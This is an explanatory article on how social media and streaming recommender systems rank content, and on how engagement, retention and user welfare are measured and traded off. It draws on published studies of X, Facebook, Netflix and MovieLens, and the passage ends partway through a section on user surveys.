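# Benefit and harm in recommender systems: how they are measured and traded off

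## How does a recommender system decide what to show?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a pool too large to browse. Recommender systems fill the home feeds of Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) and TikTok, and pick films on streaming services, products in online shops and stories in news apps. They grew out of the collaborative filtering systems of the 1990s, which relied on patterns across users, such as "people who liked this also liked that". In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) distinguish recommendation from search by the lack of a query. A recommender can show users items they did not ask for, which matters particularly for news, because people cannot search for an event they have not heard of.

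Facebook has more than 2 billion users, and according to Meta, its owner, most of them have more posts waiting than they could get through in one session. Facebook has to show some posts first, and users will never see most of the rest.

### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

X is the easiest system to follow step by step, because it is the only major social network that publishes parts of its ranking code. Researchers told Engadget that the January 2026 release was of little use for understanding how X works (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). The company published larger releases in May and August.

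When a user opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts. According to the documentation that X (2026) published in May, these come from two main sources. One is a store of recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other is a search of posts from all other accounts. A neural network turns the user's features and history into a list of numbers, a second network does the same for each post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the August code, puts the resulting pool at a few thousand posts. Facebook instead starts with posts from the user's friends, Pages and Groups, and adds recommended posts from strangers only near the end.

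Recommender systems then filter the posts. X's system removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts or with keywords that the user has muted. Facebook's removes posts that Meta has flagged for breaking its rules. X also checks for spam, gore and similar content after ranking, so it selects 50 posts to show only 35, which leaves enough to replace any it removes. It applies 26 more checks to a stranger's post than to the same post from an account the user follows. A spam detector that catches nearly all spam will also catch some legitimate posts. Removing one from a stranger does little harm, but removing one from a followed account would hide something the user had asked to see.

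For each remaining post, the system predicts what the user would do with it. X's model uses the user's recent history to estimate the probability of many actions, including liking, replying, reposting, watching the video, blocking the author and reporting the post. The August code has about sixty such predictions. According to its documentation, Meta uses more than 100 models, which draw on thousands of signals. TikTok says it scores each video by how likely the user is to interact with it. Most of these predictions concern engagement, meaning recorded behaviour towards an item, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. A few concern other things. Meta, for example, asks some users whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict which other posts people will find worthwhile.

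Recommender models are complex, but much of what they capture is simple. Cunningham (2023) writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that the best predictors of whether a user will engage with an item are often how much that user has engaged with similar items and how much other users have engaged with that item. The added complexity helps most when there is little of this history.

### The value model

A feed needs a single order, so the probabilities have to become one number per post. The formula that does this is the value model. In its basic form it is a weighted sum:

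score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

X's documentation gives this formula almost word for word. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a paper that came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) describe the formula as the industry norm. They add that a full ranking formula often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

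Take two posts and only two actions. A like has a weight of 1 throughout, and the weight of a reply varies.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, reply weight 10 | Score, reply weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 2% | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16 |
| Post B | 15% | 0.5% | 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.15 + 0.015 = 0.165 |

Post A ranks first with a reply weight of 10, but post B narrowly overtakes it with a reply weight of 3. (The two tie at 3⅓.) The posts and the reader are the same in both cases. When someone at the company lowers this one number, posts that start conversations drop relative to posts that people like and scroll past, across millions of feeds.

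The first of these settings is realistic. In X's August code a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 5, the same ratio of one to ten. Copying a post's link had a weight of 20, and a report had −234. The weight for a report multiplies the predicted chance that this viewer will report the post, and the formula doesn't count other people's reports. Some readers of the code divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* rightly calls this a myth. Reports are so rare that a small weight on them would have no effect. With X's August weights post A scores 0.15, and a predicted one-in-a-thousand chance of a report would subtract 0.234, making the total negative. X's code then squeezes the post into a narrow band at the bottom of the ranking. A negative weight like this covers only what the viewer is likely to object to, and companies have other ways of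 penalising content they consider harmful.

Published weights quickly go out of date. When Twitter first released ranking code in 2023, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, relayed an interpretation in which a reply was worth 27 retweets and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75. Those figures no longer apply, and the Knight First Amendment Institute, in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, noted that Twitter had already updated the file containing them once since the release. The August 2026 weights are also out of date. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of a release from after 24 November, found that a like now had a weight of 0.708 and that the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. Relative to a like, this penalty fell from about 86 times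 to about 79, and only the ratios between weights affect the order of a feed.

Recommender systems make further adjustments after scoring posts. X's model scores each post without reference to the others in the batch, so the scores alone could put eight posts by one author at the top of a feed. To correct for this, the August code lowers the scores of an author's additional posts. The second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from strangers keep 75%. Another step spreads out similar posts. X adds advertising last, and may move ordinary posts so that an ad does not appear beside something its buyer would object to. Facebook's system makes similar adjustments, such as avoiding runs of posts from the same Page.

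### Engagement and retention

Cunningham argues that the weights are meant to increase retention, and that engagement is only a means to it. Retention is whether and how often users come back, usually counted as daily active users. By his account, the leaders of these companies care about retention most and would give up a good deal of engagement to get more of it. He points out that most publicly traded platforms report their number of active users every quarter, and he knows of none that reports total engagement. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, a summary of The New York Times's report on a leaked TikTok document, likewise gives the company's primary goal as adding daily active users.

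Companies still predict engagement, because a single post's effect on retention is very hard to predict. A like arrives within seconds and is tied to one item, and a large platform collects enormous numbers of them. Whether someone opens the app next month depends on everything they see in the meantime and on much else, so nobody can observe how much one video contributed.

So the companies use engagement as a stand-in and try to choose weights that will bring people back. Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to find those weights. Experiments have to be large and long, which leaves time to try only a few combinations, and ordinary usage data are a poor guide because heavy and light users differ in ways the data do not record. Their workshop participants shared the rule of thumb that actions requiring effort or showing intent, such as a long comment or a bookmark, are better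 predictors of whether someone will return than quick actions are. YouTube made a similar change in 2012, when it stopped ranking for clicks alone and added watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long term.

Claims like that one are based on A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product, such as the current feed and one that gives more weight to replies. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before the test begins. If their behavior then differs by more than chance would explain, the change in the product is the cause.

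Companies typically test a feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. To measure slower effects, they also keep a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdout, on the old version after launch and compare them with everyone else over six to twelve months.

Several companies have used such experiments to compare their ranked feed with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. People who got the chronological version used the product less:

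- In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended.
- In 2020, over three months, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.
- Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

These figures measure use, not retention. According to Cunningham's summary, ranked feeds raise long-run daily active users, a measure of retention, by between 1% and 9%, and time spent by between 10% and 99%. The direction of these effects seems solid, since staff from multiple platforms told the workshop the same thing and said the effects lasted for months or years. Their size is much less certain. Neither Facebook experiment has a published effect on daily active users, so outsiders mostly have to rely on people who have seen the internal results for the range.

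The experiments also do not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. The ranked feeds contained many other terms, including some for quality, and the "chronological" feeds usually kept some quality filters and diversity rules. The experiments measured effects only on the people reading the feed. If those people post less or reply less to their friends, the friends have less reason to open the app, so Cunningham expects the full effect of ranking to be larger than the experiments show.

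### Who else is affected

Higher retention benefits the company. Stray and colleagues also name users, content producers and non-users as stakeholders. On services that sell advertising, advertisers are stakeholders too.

Users benefit when the feed shows them something they would not have found, such as news of a flood in the town where their parents live. The same predictions that select such posts can also harm users. A person with an eating disorder may watch dieting videos to the end, and a system that ranks by watch time will then show them more. Engagement data cannot establish whether what people choose to watch is good for them. A Stanford-led study described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) found that X's ranking counts outrage as interest.

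Ranking can give an audience to creators who have none. X's August code can lift a post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in a stranger's feed. But ranking by engagement rewards a stolen joke as readily as an original one, and Cunningham thinks Facebook drove good creators to other platforms partly by letting copied posts spread.

Advertisers can reach people who are likely to want what they sell, such as runners for a maker of running shoes. Their typical complaint is that their ads appear beside objectionable content, such as a shoe ad under a video of a street killing.

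Effects on society are the hardest to trace to a single feed. Prompt news of a new law or an outbreak benefits the public, including people who never open the app, but false stories harm it. Cunningham, citing reporting by BuzzFeed, writes that in the summer of 2016 misinformation made up half of Facebook's most-seen posts about the US election.

The basic value model covers only one of these parties, the viewer, because it adds up predictions of what the viewer will do. Other parties' interests affect the score only if the company adds a term for them. Facebook has at least one such term, a prediction of whether a user's reaction to a Page's post will encourage the person who runs the Page to share more. People who do not use the service leave no clicks to predict, so a company that wants to count the effects on them has to measure them some other way.

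## Is what people choose to watch or read good for them?

There is a simple argument that ranking by engagement benefits users:

1. Engagement records what people choose.
2. People choose what they want.
3. Getting what they want is good for them.

If all three premises are true, the feed people use most is also the one that does them the most good. The argument is persuasive because people choose to open the app and know their own tastes better than an engineer does. But each premise fails in some cases, and how far the argument holds depends largely on how common those cases are.

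The answer also depends on what "want" means. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from behaviour, for example that someone who watches ten cooking videos wants cooking videos. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. A reflective preference is what a person wants after thinking it over and endorses wanting. Suppose a woman clicks on celebrity gossip every evening but tells a survey that she would rather see science. If she would stand by that answer on reflection, her clicks are misleading. But if she thinks gossip is a perfectly good way to unwind after work, and said "science" because it sounded better, her clicks are the better guide. Nobody can observe reflective preferences directly, so a company has to infer them from what people do and say.

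### Three theories of welfare

Whether getting what you want is good for you depends on what welfare is, meaning what makes a person's life go well for them. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three groups. Hedonists hold that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering. Desire theorists hold that it consists of getting what you want. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and health, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

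A man might pick up his phone at ten in the evening to watch a few short videos, still be watching at midnight and regret it.

If a man watches videos for two hours one evening and later regrets it, a hedonist judges the evening by adding up how it felt to him. If the videos amused him, those two hours were good for him, and he may even be wrong to regret them. The hedonist counts his regret only as a brief bad feeling, and also counts his tiredness the next day. If he was bored and half numb for most of the evening, it was bad for him, however many videos he finished.

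The man wanted the next video each time he swiped, but he also wanted to be asleep by eleven, and a desire theorist has to deal with that conflict. Many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if well informed and thinking clearly. On that version, his regret is good evidence that the evening went badly, but not proof, since he might feel guilty about resting and reject that guilt on reflection.

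An objective-list theorist asks what the viewer watched and what he gave up to watch it. Two hours of watching someone restore an old clock might have taught him something, while two hundred clips of strangers falling over probably didn't, and he lost sleep either way. On this theory, the evening could be bad for him even if he enjoyed it and never regretted it.

According to the simplest desire theory, getting what you want is good for you by definition. A hedonist accepts this only when people want what they will enjoy, and an objective-list theorist accepts it only when people want things worth having.

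These theories can recommend different articles to the same reader. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) trained one set of models to predict which news articles a person would "actually" want to read and another to predict which they would "ideally" want to read. Each of 6,488 new participants received a single recommendation, based on one of the two predictions or picked at random. For 2,504 people, the two predictions favored different articles. For example, the "ideal" models were more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" models were more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal.

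Among those 2,504 people, 52% chose to read the article that matched their actual preference, against 40% for the one that matched their ideal preference. Everyone then had to read the article they had been recommended. On a seven-point scale, people enjoyed the "actual" articles more (4.02 against 3.52), but the "ideal" ones left them feeling better off (3.91 against 3.20) and more satisfied with how they had spent their time (4.26 against 3.87). A hedonist who looked only at enjoyment would therefore pick the scandal, while someone who goes by reflective preferences would probably pick the finance tips. The "ideal" group was also slightly more inclined to use the service again (3.48 against 3.30), which would interest a company concerned with retention, though this was only a stated intention after one article.

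### When people choose what they do not want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of people who choose things they do not want. It introduces the model with the example of a party guest who has absent-mindedly emptied a bowl of potato chips and now hopes that nobody will refill it. A host who takes the empty bowl as a sign of enjoyment will bring more.

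They treat the user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model counts only its interests as the user's. The user goes through a stream of items one at a time, and four parameters determine how the session goes:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
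- *p* is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The paper calls this "moreishness".
- *W* is what the user would gain by spending the same time on something else.

At first system 2 is interested. This lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. Then system 2 has had enough and gets nothing more out of the feed, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook system 1. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs the user *W*, the value of what they could have been doing instead. Adding the two phases together gives:

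expected items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. The user knows the average value of a visit and stays away if it is negative.

Let *W* be 1, *v* be 2 and *q* be 0.9, and suppose the platform makes its content more and more moreish without changing anything else:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed per session | User's utility |
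|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (user stays away) |

Raising *p* from 0 to 0.8 lengthens sessions by 40% and cuts the user's utility by 40%. This change would look like a success in an A/B test judged by time spent. Retention would not reveal the harm either, because the user keeps coming back as long as a visit has any value. At a *p* of about 0.91, a visit no longer has any value, and the user, who is by then one of the platform's heaviest, suddenly quits.

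The platform could also have reached an average of 14 items per session by holding system 2's interest for longer, with *p* at 0 and *q* at about 0.93. The user's utility would then be 14 instead of 6. The platform cannot tell the two cases apart from session length alone. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so greed does not explain the mistake. A well-meaning outsider who re-ranked the feed using the same behavioural data would make it too.

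Moreish content isn't always bad in this model. Suppose that more tempting items are also better, so that *v* rises steadily from 2 to 3 as *p* goes from 0 to 1. Utility then rises with engagement at first and peaks at about 14.7, when sessions average 12 items. After that, engagement keeps rising to nearly 30 items while utility falls to zero. A platform that measures only engagement cannot tell when further increases begin to lower utility.

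The model depends heavily on counting only system 2. Enjoyment from system 1 in the second phase counts for nothing, and a hedonist would object to that. If the man with the short videos was laughing until midnight, the model leaves out something that matters. On the other hand, it assumes more self-knowledge than some people have. Someone who always expects to watch for ten minutes but stays for two hours might keep opening an app that makes them worse off on every visit.

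### Temptation and the alternatives

Kleinberg and colleagues ask how long a person stays. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, ask which item the person picks, which suits YouTube or Netflix better than a feed of short posts. In their model each item has some enrichment, meaning whatever the user really wants to get out of it, and some temptation, meaning its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

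choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and when it is low, temptation largely determines what a person chooses. The options always include something outside the platform.

Suppose λ is 0.25 and the options have these values:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
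| Cat videos | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Outside option: online gambling | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Outside option: studying for an exam | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |

If the platform recommends the lecture to a user who would otherwise gamble, the user still gambles. The science show is tempting enough that the user picks it over gambling and gets an enrichment of 5. Adding cat videos to the list would reduce that to 1, because the user would pick them instead. An additional recommendation can therefore do a lot of harm here, whereas in standard models it can do none because the user is free to ignore it.

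A student with an upcoming exam needs a different recommendation. The science show would draw the student away from studying and reduce enrichment from 9 to 5. The platform does best by recommending the lecture, because it is dull enough that the student will go back to studying.

Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is to recommend, each time, the one item that leads to the most enrichment on average, including the enrichment from whatever the user does instead if they ignore it. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which outside option the user has at that moment. In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this policy beat ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. When the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives, ranking by clicks also beat ranking by enrichment alone because it kept people away from something worse,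 a benefit that critics of engagement tend to miss.

The simulated users behave exactly as the model says, so these results show what would follow if the model were right. A further test used real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but Anwar and colleagues had to simulate the choices between films, and they assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings. They suggest that a real platform could use brief surveys to find out how enriching its users' alternatives are, but a platform that sells advertising would have little reason to send a student back to studying.

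### What happened on Twitter and X

In both models, what people engage with can differ from what benefits them. To find out whether this happens in a real feed, Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person and the first ten from the person's chronological feed. Participants then went through all the tweets in random order and said what emotions each author expressed, how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

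The paper gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one. Compared with the chronological feed:

- Tweets in the engagement-based feed expressed more anger (0.47 SD). Among political tweets alone the difference was 0.75 SD.
- They expressed more out-group animosity, meaning hostility towards the opposing political side (0.24 SD).
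- They made readers feel worse about their own political out-group (−0.17 SD).
- Readers felt angrier (0.27 SD), but also slightly happier (0.12 SD).

Overall, people preferred the engagement-based feed to the chronological one by only 0.06 SD, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 SD. These results give little support to the idea that people simply want angrier tweets than the accounts they follow happen to post. Yet in Twitter's own experiment, people had looked at far fewer posts on a chronological feed. Behaviour therefore favoured the ranked feed much more strongly than people's stated views of individual tweets did.

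Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-based feed, and its tweets made people happier. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem.

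The third feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of them already picked for engagement. A platform with thousands of candidate posts might find civil ones from the other political side that people would welcome. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the feelings people reported right after reading a tweet may not last.

The Stanford-led study of X mentioned earlier compared people's feeds with what they say matters to them in life (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*). The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They measured each person's values using a standard list of 19, including tradition, caring and societal security. A language model trained on human judgements labelled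 the values that posts expressed. The researchers could then check which posts from followed accounts X promoted in the "For You" feed, and whether these matched the user's values.

The study reports the match as a correlation, where 1 means the two rankings of values agree perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For posts from accounts people followed, the correlation with their own values was 0.30, and it did not differ by party. For what the feed's ranking promoted, it was −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive. The feed's ranking favoured posts about tradition, following rules and security over posts about caring and concern for others.

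Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain much of this. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but for posts they replied to, the correlation with their values was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X gave them far more weight than likes. So if a Democrat argues with a post they dislike, the system may show them more like it, and they may argue with those too. This weakens the premise that engagement records what people choose, because someone who chooses to write an angry reply has not thereby chosen to see ten more such posts.

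The evidence for this explanation is thin. The data on participants' own likes, reposts and replies cover 961 actions by 149 people, of which only about 65 would be replies. The researchers also didn't test whether replying changed anyone's feed. Democrats may also see more posts they disagree with because right-leaning posts get more engagement on X from everyone. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* overstates the findings by reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since likes and reposts showed the opposite. A mismatch of values is also not a harm in itself, since a person who cares most about kindness may still want to read about a burglary on their street.

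X has since changed its ranking, according to its former head of product, Nikita Bier. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes a response in which Bier agreed that predicted replies had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait. He said that in July 2026 X multiplied the weight of a predicted reply by fifteen for friends' posts, and that ragebait then fell by an order of magnitude, but he gave no data. If he is right, the problem was less that X used behaviour as a guide than that it treated a reply to a stranger like a reply to a friend.

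### In defence of going by behaviour

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, with good reason. Saying in a survey that you want more in-depth reporting takes no effort, while reading it takes up your evening. People also tend to give answers that make them look good or that they think the researcher wants. Khambatta and colleagues asked people what they would "ideally" read, wording that encourages flattering answers. *Recommendation and Temptation* reports that one of its authors chose the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and eventually watched it on a fifteen-hour flight.

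Critics can also blame an algorithm for what people sought out themselves. As Milli and colleagues point out, studies found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube videos through subscriptions and links from other sites. Before those studies, many people believed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to such videos step by step.

Platforms also risk paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. A nurse who comes home from a night shift and watches silly videos for an hour may know what she needs. If the platform shows her documentaries because most people say they want to watch more of them, it has replaced her judgement with its own. The preferences people form on reflection aren't always wiser, because some come from guilt or snobbery.

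Anwar and colleagues reply that their system imposes nothing on users. It has to serve either the self that plans or the self that gives in, they argue, and serving the second is also a choice. They are right that ranking by engagement isn't neutral. Their claim that users who could choose in advance would always pick the system that resists temptation is less convincing, because it follows from how they define enrichment. Actual people might choose differently, as the nurse would if she calmly decided in advance that she wants cat videos after work.

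The case for treating behaviour as a revealed preference is strongest for actions such as following an account or reposting something under your own name. In the study of X, both matched people's values fairly well, but replies did not. A system can give more weight to behaviour that involves more thought without surveying anyone. This fits the rule of thumb among platform staff that actions requiring effort predict retention better than quick ones, although angry replies also take effort. Behaviour still leaves out a lot, such as whether someone wishes they had stopped an hour ago, and a platform has to ask users to find that out.

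### When the feed changes what people want

People's tastes change with what they see, but the discussion so far has treated them as fixed and hard to discover. If a feed can change what people want, it can satisfy them either by finding things they already like or by shifting their tastes toward what it has.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, study recommenders that learn by trial and error to maximise engagement over a long period. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content suits them or because people who have them react more predictably. A system with a long-term goal, such as retention, can therefore gain by moving people towards those tastes, even if nobody designed it to.

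They tested the idea on simulated users whose tastes changed over time. In each run they added up the value of the items a user chose, judged by three sets of preferences: those the user had at each moment, those the user started with, and those the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They call the last set "natural" preferences.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences |
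|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for changing preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best on engagement and by the preferences of the users it had changed. By the preferences those users began with, its recommendations had slightly negative value. Even the recommender that optimized only for the next item shifted people's tastes, though less. The version with a penalty produced somewhat less engagement but did much better by the other two standards.

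Carroll and colleagues set up the simulation so that changing people's tastes would improve the recommender's results, so it shows that the problem can arise but not how often it does. There is some evidence that real feeds change people. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to the ranked feed or the chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed used X more, and their opinions became more conservative on some issues, including the war in Ukraine. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, which suggests that turning off a ranked feed may not undo its effects. The experiment measured changes in political opinions rather than tastes in videos, and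 nothing in it suggests that X was trying to cause them.

If a feed shapes what people want, we have to decide which of their preferences should count. Suppose two people have used the same app for a year. One had no interest in chess, kept seeing chess videos and now loves the game. The other had a mild interest in politics and now wants to watch nothing but furious commentary. Judged by their current preferences, the app has served both of them well. By this standard, a company could change people's preferences in any way without doing wrong, as long as it then satisfied the new ones.

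Judged by their initial preferences, the recommender has served both people badly. That seems wrong about the chess player, and a system that followed this standard strictly would try to keep everyone's tastes as they were. "Natural" preferences do not separate the two people either, since neither would have developed their current tastes with random recommendations. A random feed also influences people, and its influence is hard to call natural. Carroll and colleagues do not claim to have found the right standard. They hedge by giving equal weight to current, initial and "natural" preferences in their penalised recommender.

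We could also use reflective preferences to tell the two apart, by asking whether each person, knowing how the feed had changed them, would be glad of the change. The chess player probably would be. But the other viewer might be too, because his year of watching videos also shaped the standards by which he judges the change. An objective-list theorist can still say that he is worse off if he has lost friends and learned little that is true. But a designer who acts on that judgment has to defend a view about what is good for someone who disagrees with it.

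## How is the benefit to users measured?

Engineers have to decide whether to launch a new ranking without an agreed theory of welfare, so they use what they can record, from predicted film ratings to people's answers about how happy they are. All of these measures have some connection with benefit, but each can rise while users gain nothing.

### Testing predictions on old data

The easiest test to run uses ratings or clicks that a service has already collected. Engineers hide some of them from the recommender, have it predict the hidden ones, and count the errors. They call the result offline accuracy.

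A recommender can do well on this test and still be bad at ordering its top recommendations, which is the part of its job that people notice. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the film site MovieLens asked members to guess how they would rate films they had not seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares these guesses with the site's predictions in the 551 cases where the member later rated the film. The guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings, and the site's predictions had a correlation of 0.34. Stronger recommenders that the researchers built reached between 0.54 and 0.59. Among the hundred films that MovieLens ranked highest for a member, the site's predictions put two films in the right order 56% of the time, compared with 70% for members' guesses and 50% for chance.

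When accuracy is measured over the whole catalogue, much of a recommender's score comes from telling good films from bad ones, which is easy when thousands of people have rated them. But users never see most of the bad films. They care about the order of the films at the top, and a recommender can score well overall while ordering those films poorly.

Old ratings have faults too. People rate films they chose to watch, which are mostly films they expected to like. When MovieLens members rated the same film twice, typically three years apart, the two ratings were identical only 49% of the time. Earlier experiments cited by Chen and colleagues found that showing people a predicted rating pulls their own rating towards it, so a site that displays its predictions can make its recommender look more accurate than it is. The MovieLens comparison depends on 277 keen film raters who chose to answer,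 and its exact figures may not apply to Netflix or TikTok.

### Counting clicks and visits

Engagement is an ambiguous measure of what users like. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, someone who likes a photo of a celebrity at the Grammys might like the Grammys, the celebrity or her dress. A small share of users also produces most of the engagement, so the totals mainly reflect their tastes.

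Engagement is also easy to game. In 2019 Facebook found that foreigners, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American groups and pages for Black, Christian and Native American users. They mainly copied posts that had already attracted a lot of engagement.

Retention is harder than engagement to inflate with low-value posts such as stolen jokes. Jonathan Stray, who took part in the workshop, argues in Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that people who return to a product for months or years are getting something out of it. That seems right, but the benefit may be very small. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users can keep returning to a feed that does them hardly any good. People may also return because their friends post there, whatever they think of the feed.

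Retention is slow to measure as well. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and passed that of a holdout group. A company that looked only at the first three weeks would have concluded that the change drove people away.

Companies can also raise retention without improving anything, for instance by sending more notifications. Measured retention depends heavily on what they count as a return. Some Meta researchers count a return only if the person watches more videos than the least active 5% of active users, which excludes people who opened the app by accident.

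### Why better recommendations can lower the average

Even a company that knows which items people liked has to choose between counting them and averaging them. An experiment at Netflix shows how much this choice can matter. Aridor, Chou and colleagues, all of whom worked at Netflix, studied 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days from February to April 2025 in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026). One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every update Netflix released during the experiment.

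The updates made people watch slightly more. Viewing hours rose by 0.37%, days with at least one play by 0.21% and the number of different titles played by 1.2%. Subscribers watched 1.3% more titles to at least the 30-minute mark (or to the end, if shorter) on the first day, and gave 0.57% more thumbs up. But the share of titles that reached 30 minutes and the share that received a thumbs up both fell slightly.

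Suppose a subscriber watches four films in a month and likes three. A better recommender finds her two more to watch on evenings when she would otherwise have given up browsing, and she likes one of them. She now likes four films instead of three, but the share of her films that she likes has dropped from 75% to 67%.

Better recommendations can also raise the average, by replacing a blockbuster a viewer would have found passable with a less famous film she loves. Netflix's updates moved recommendations away from the most popular 5% of titles and towards moderately popular ones. Whether the average rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

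Aridor and colleagues think the extra titles explain the fall, because the more titles people played, the worse the later ones matched their tastes. That is plausible, but when they tried to control for the extra titles, they could not tell whether the remaining matches had got better or worse.

A company that judged recommenders by the average rating might have rejected these updates. One that judges them by the number of titles people finish has the opposite problem, because it will favor anything that gets people to watch more. Neither figure includes what subscribers gave up to watch, and Netflix would have no record of it if the woman in the example lost four hours of sleep to the two extra films.

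### Turning a few answers into everyone's feed

Companies can ask users what they thought of an item rather than guess from their clicks. An item-level survey is a question about one item the user has just seen, such as whether a video was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys, although the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that using them to choose content is "far from pervasive".

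Few users respond to surveys. MovieLens users did not respond to 98.8% of its three million prompts. The Chinese video app Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). The company therefore gets at most one answer for every 10,000 views and has to predict the rest, which takes four steps.

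First, the company picks a sample of views to survey. Kuaishou surveys only viewers who have watched seven seconds or half of the video, which excludes people who swiped away immediately. Meta has run surveys that include them.

Next, the platform asks one short question. Kuaishou asks, "Are you satisfied with this video?" and lets users answer that they are not sure. On Facebook Reels, Meta asks viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video matches their interests.

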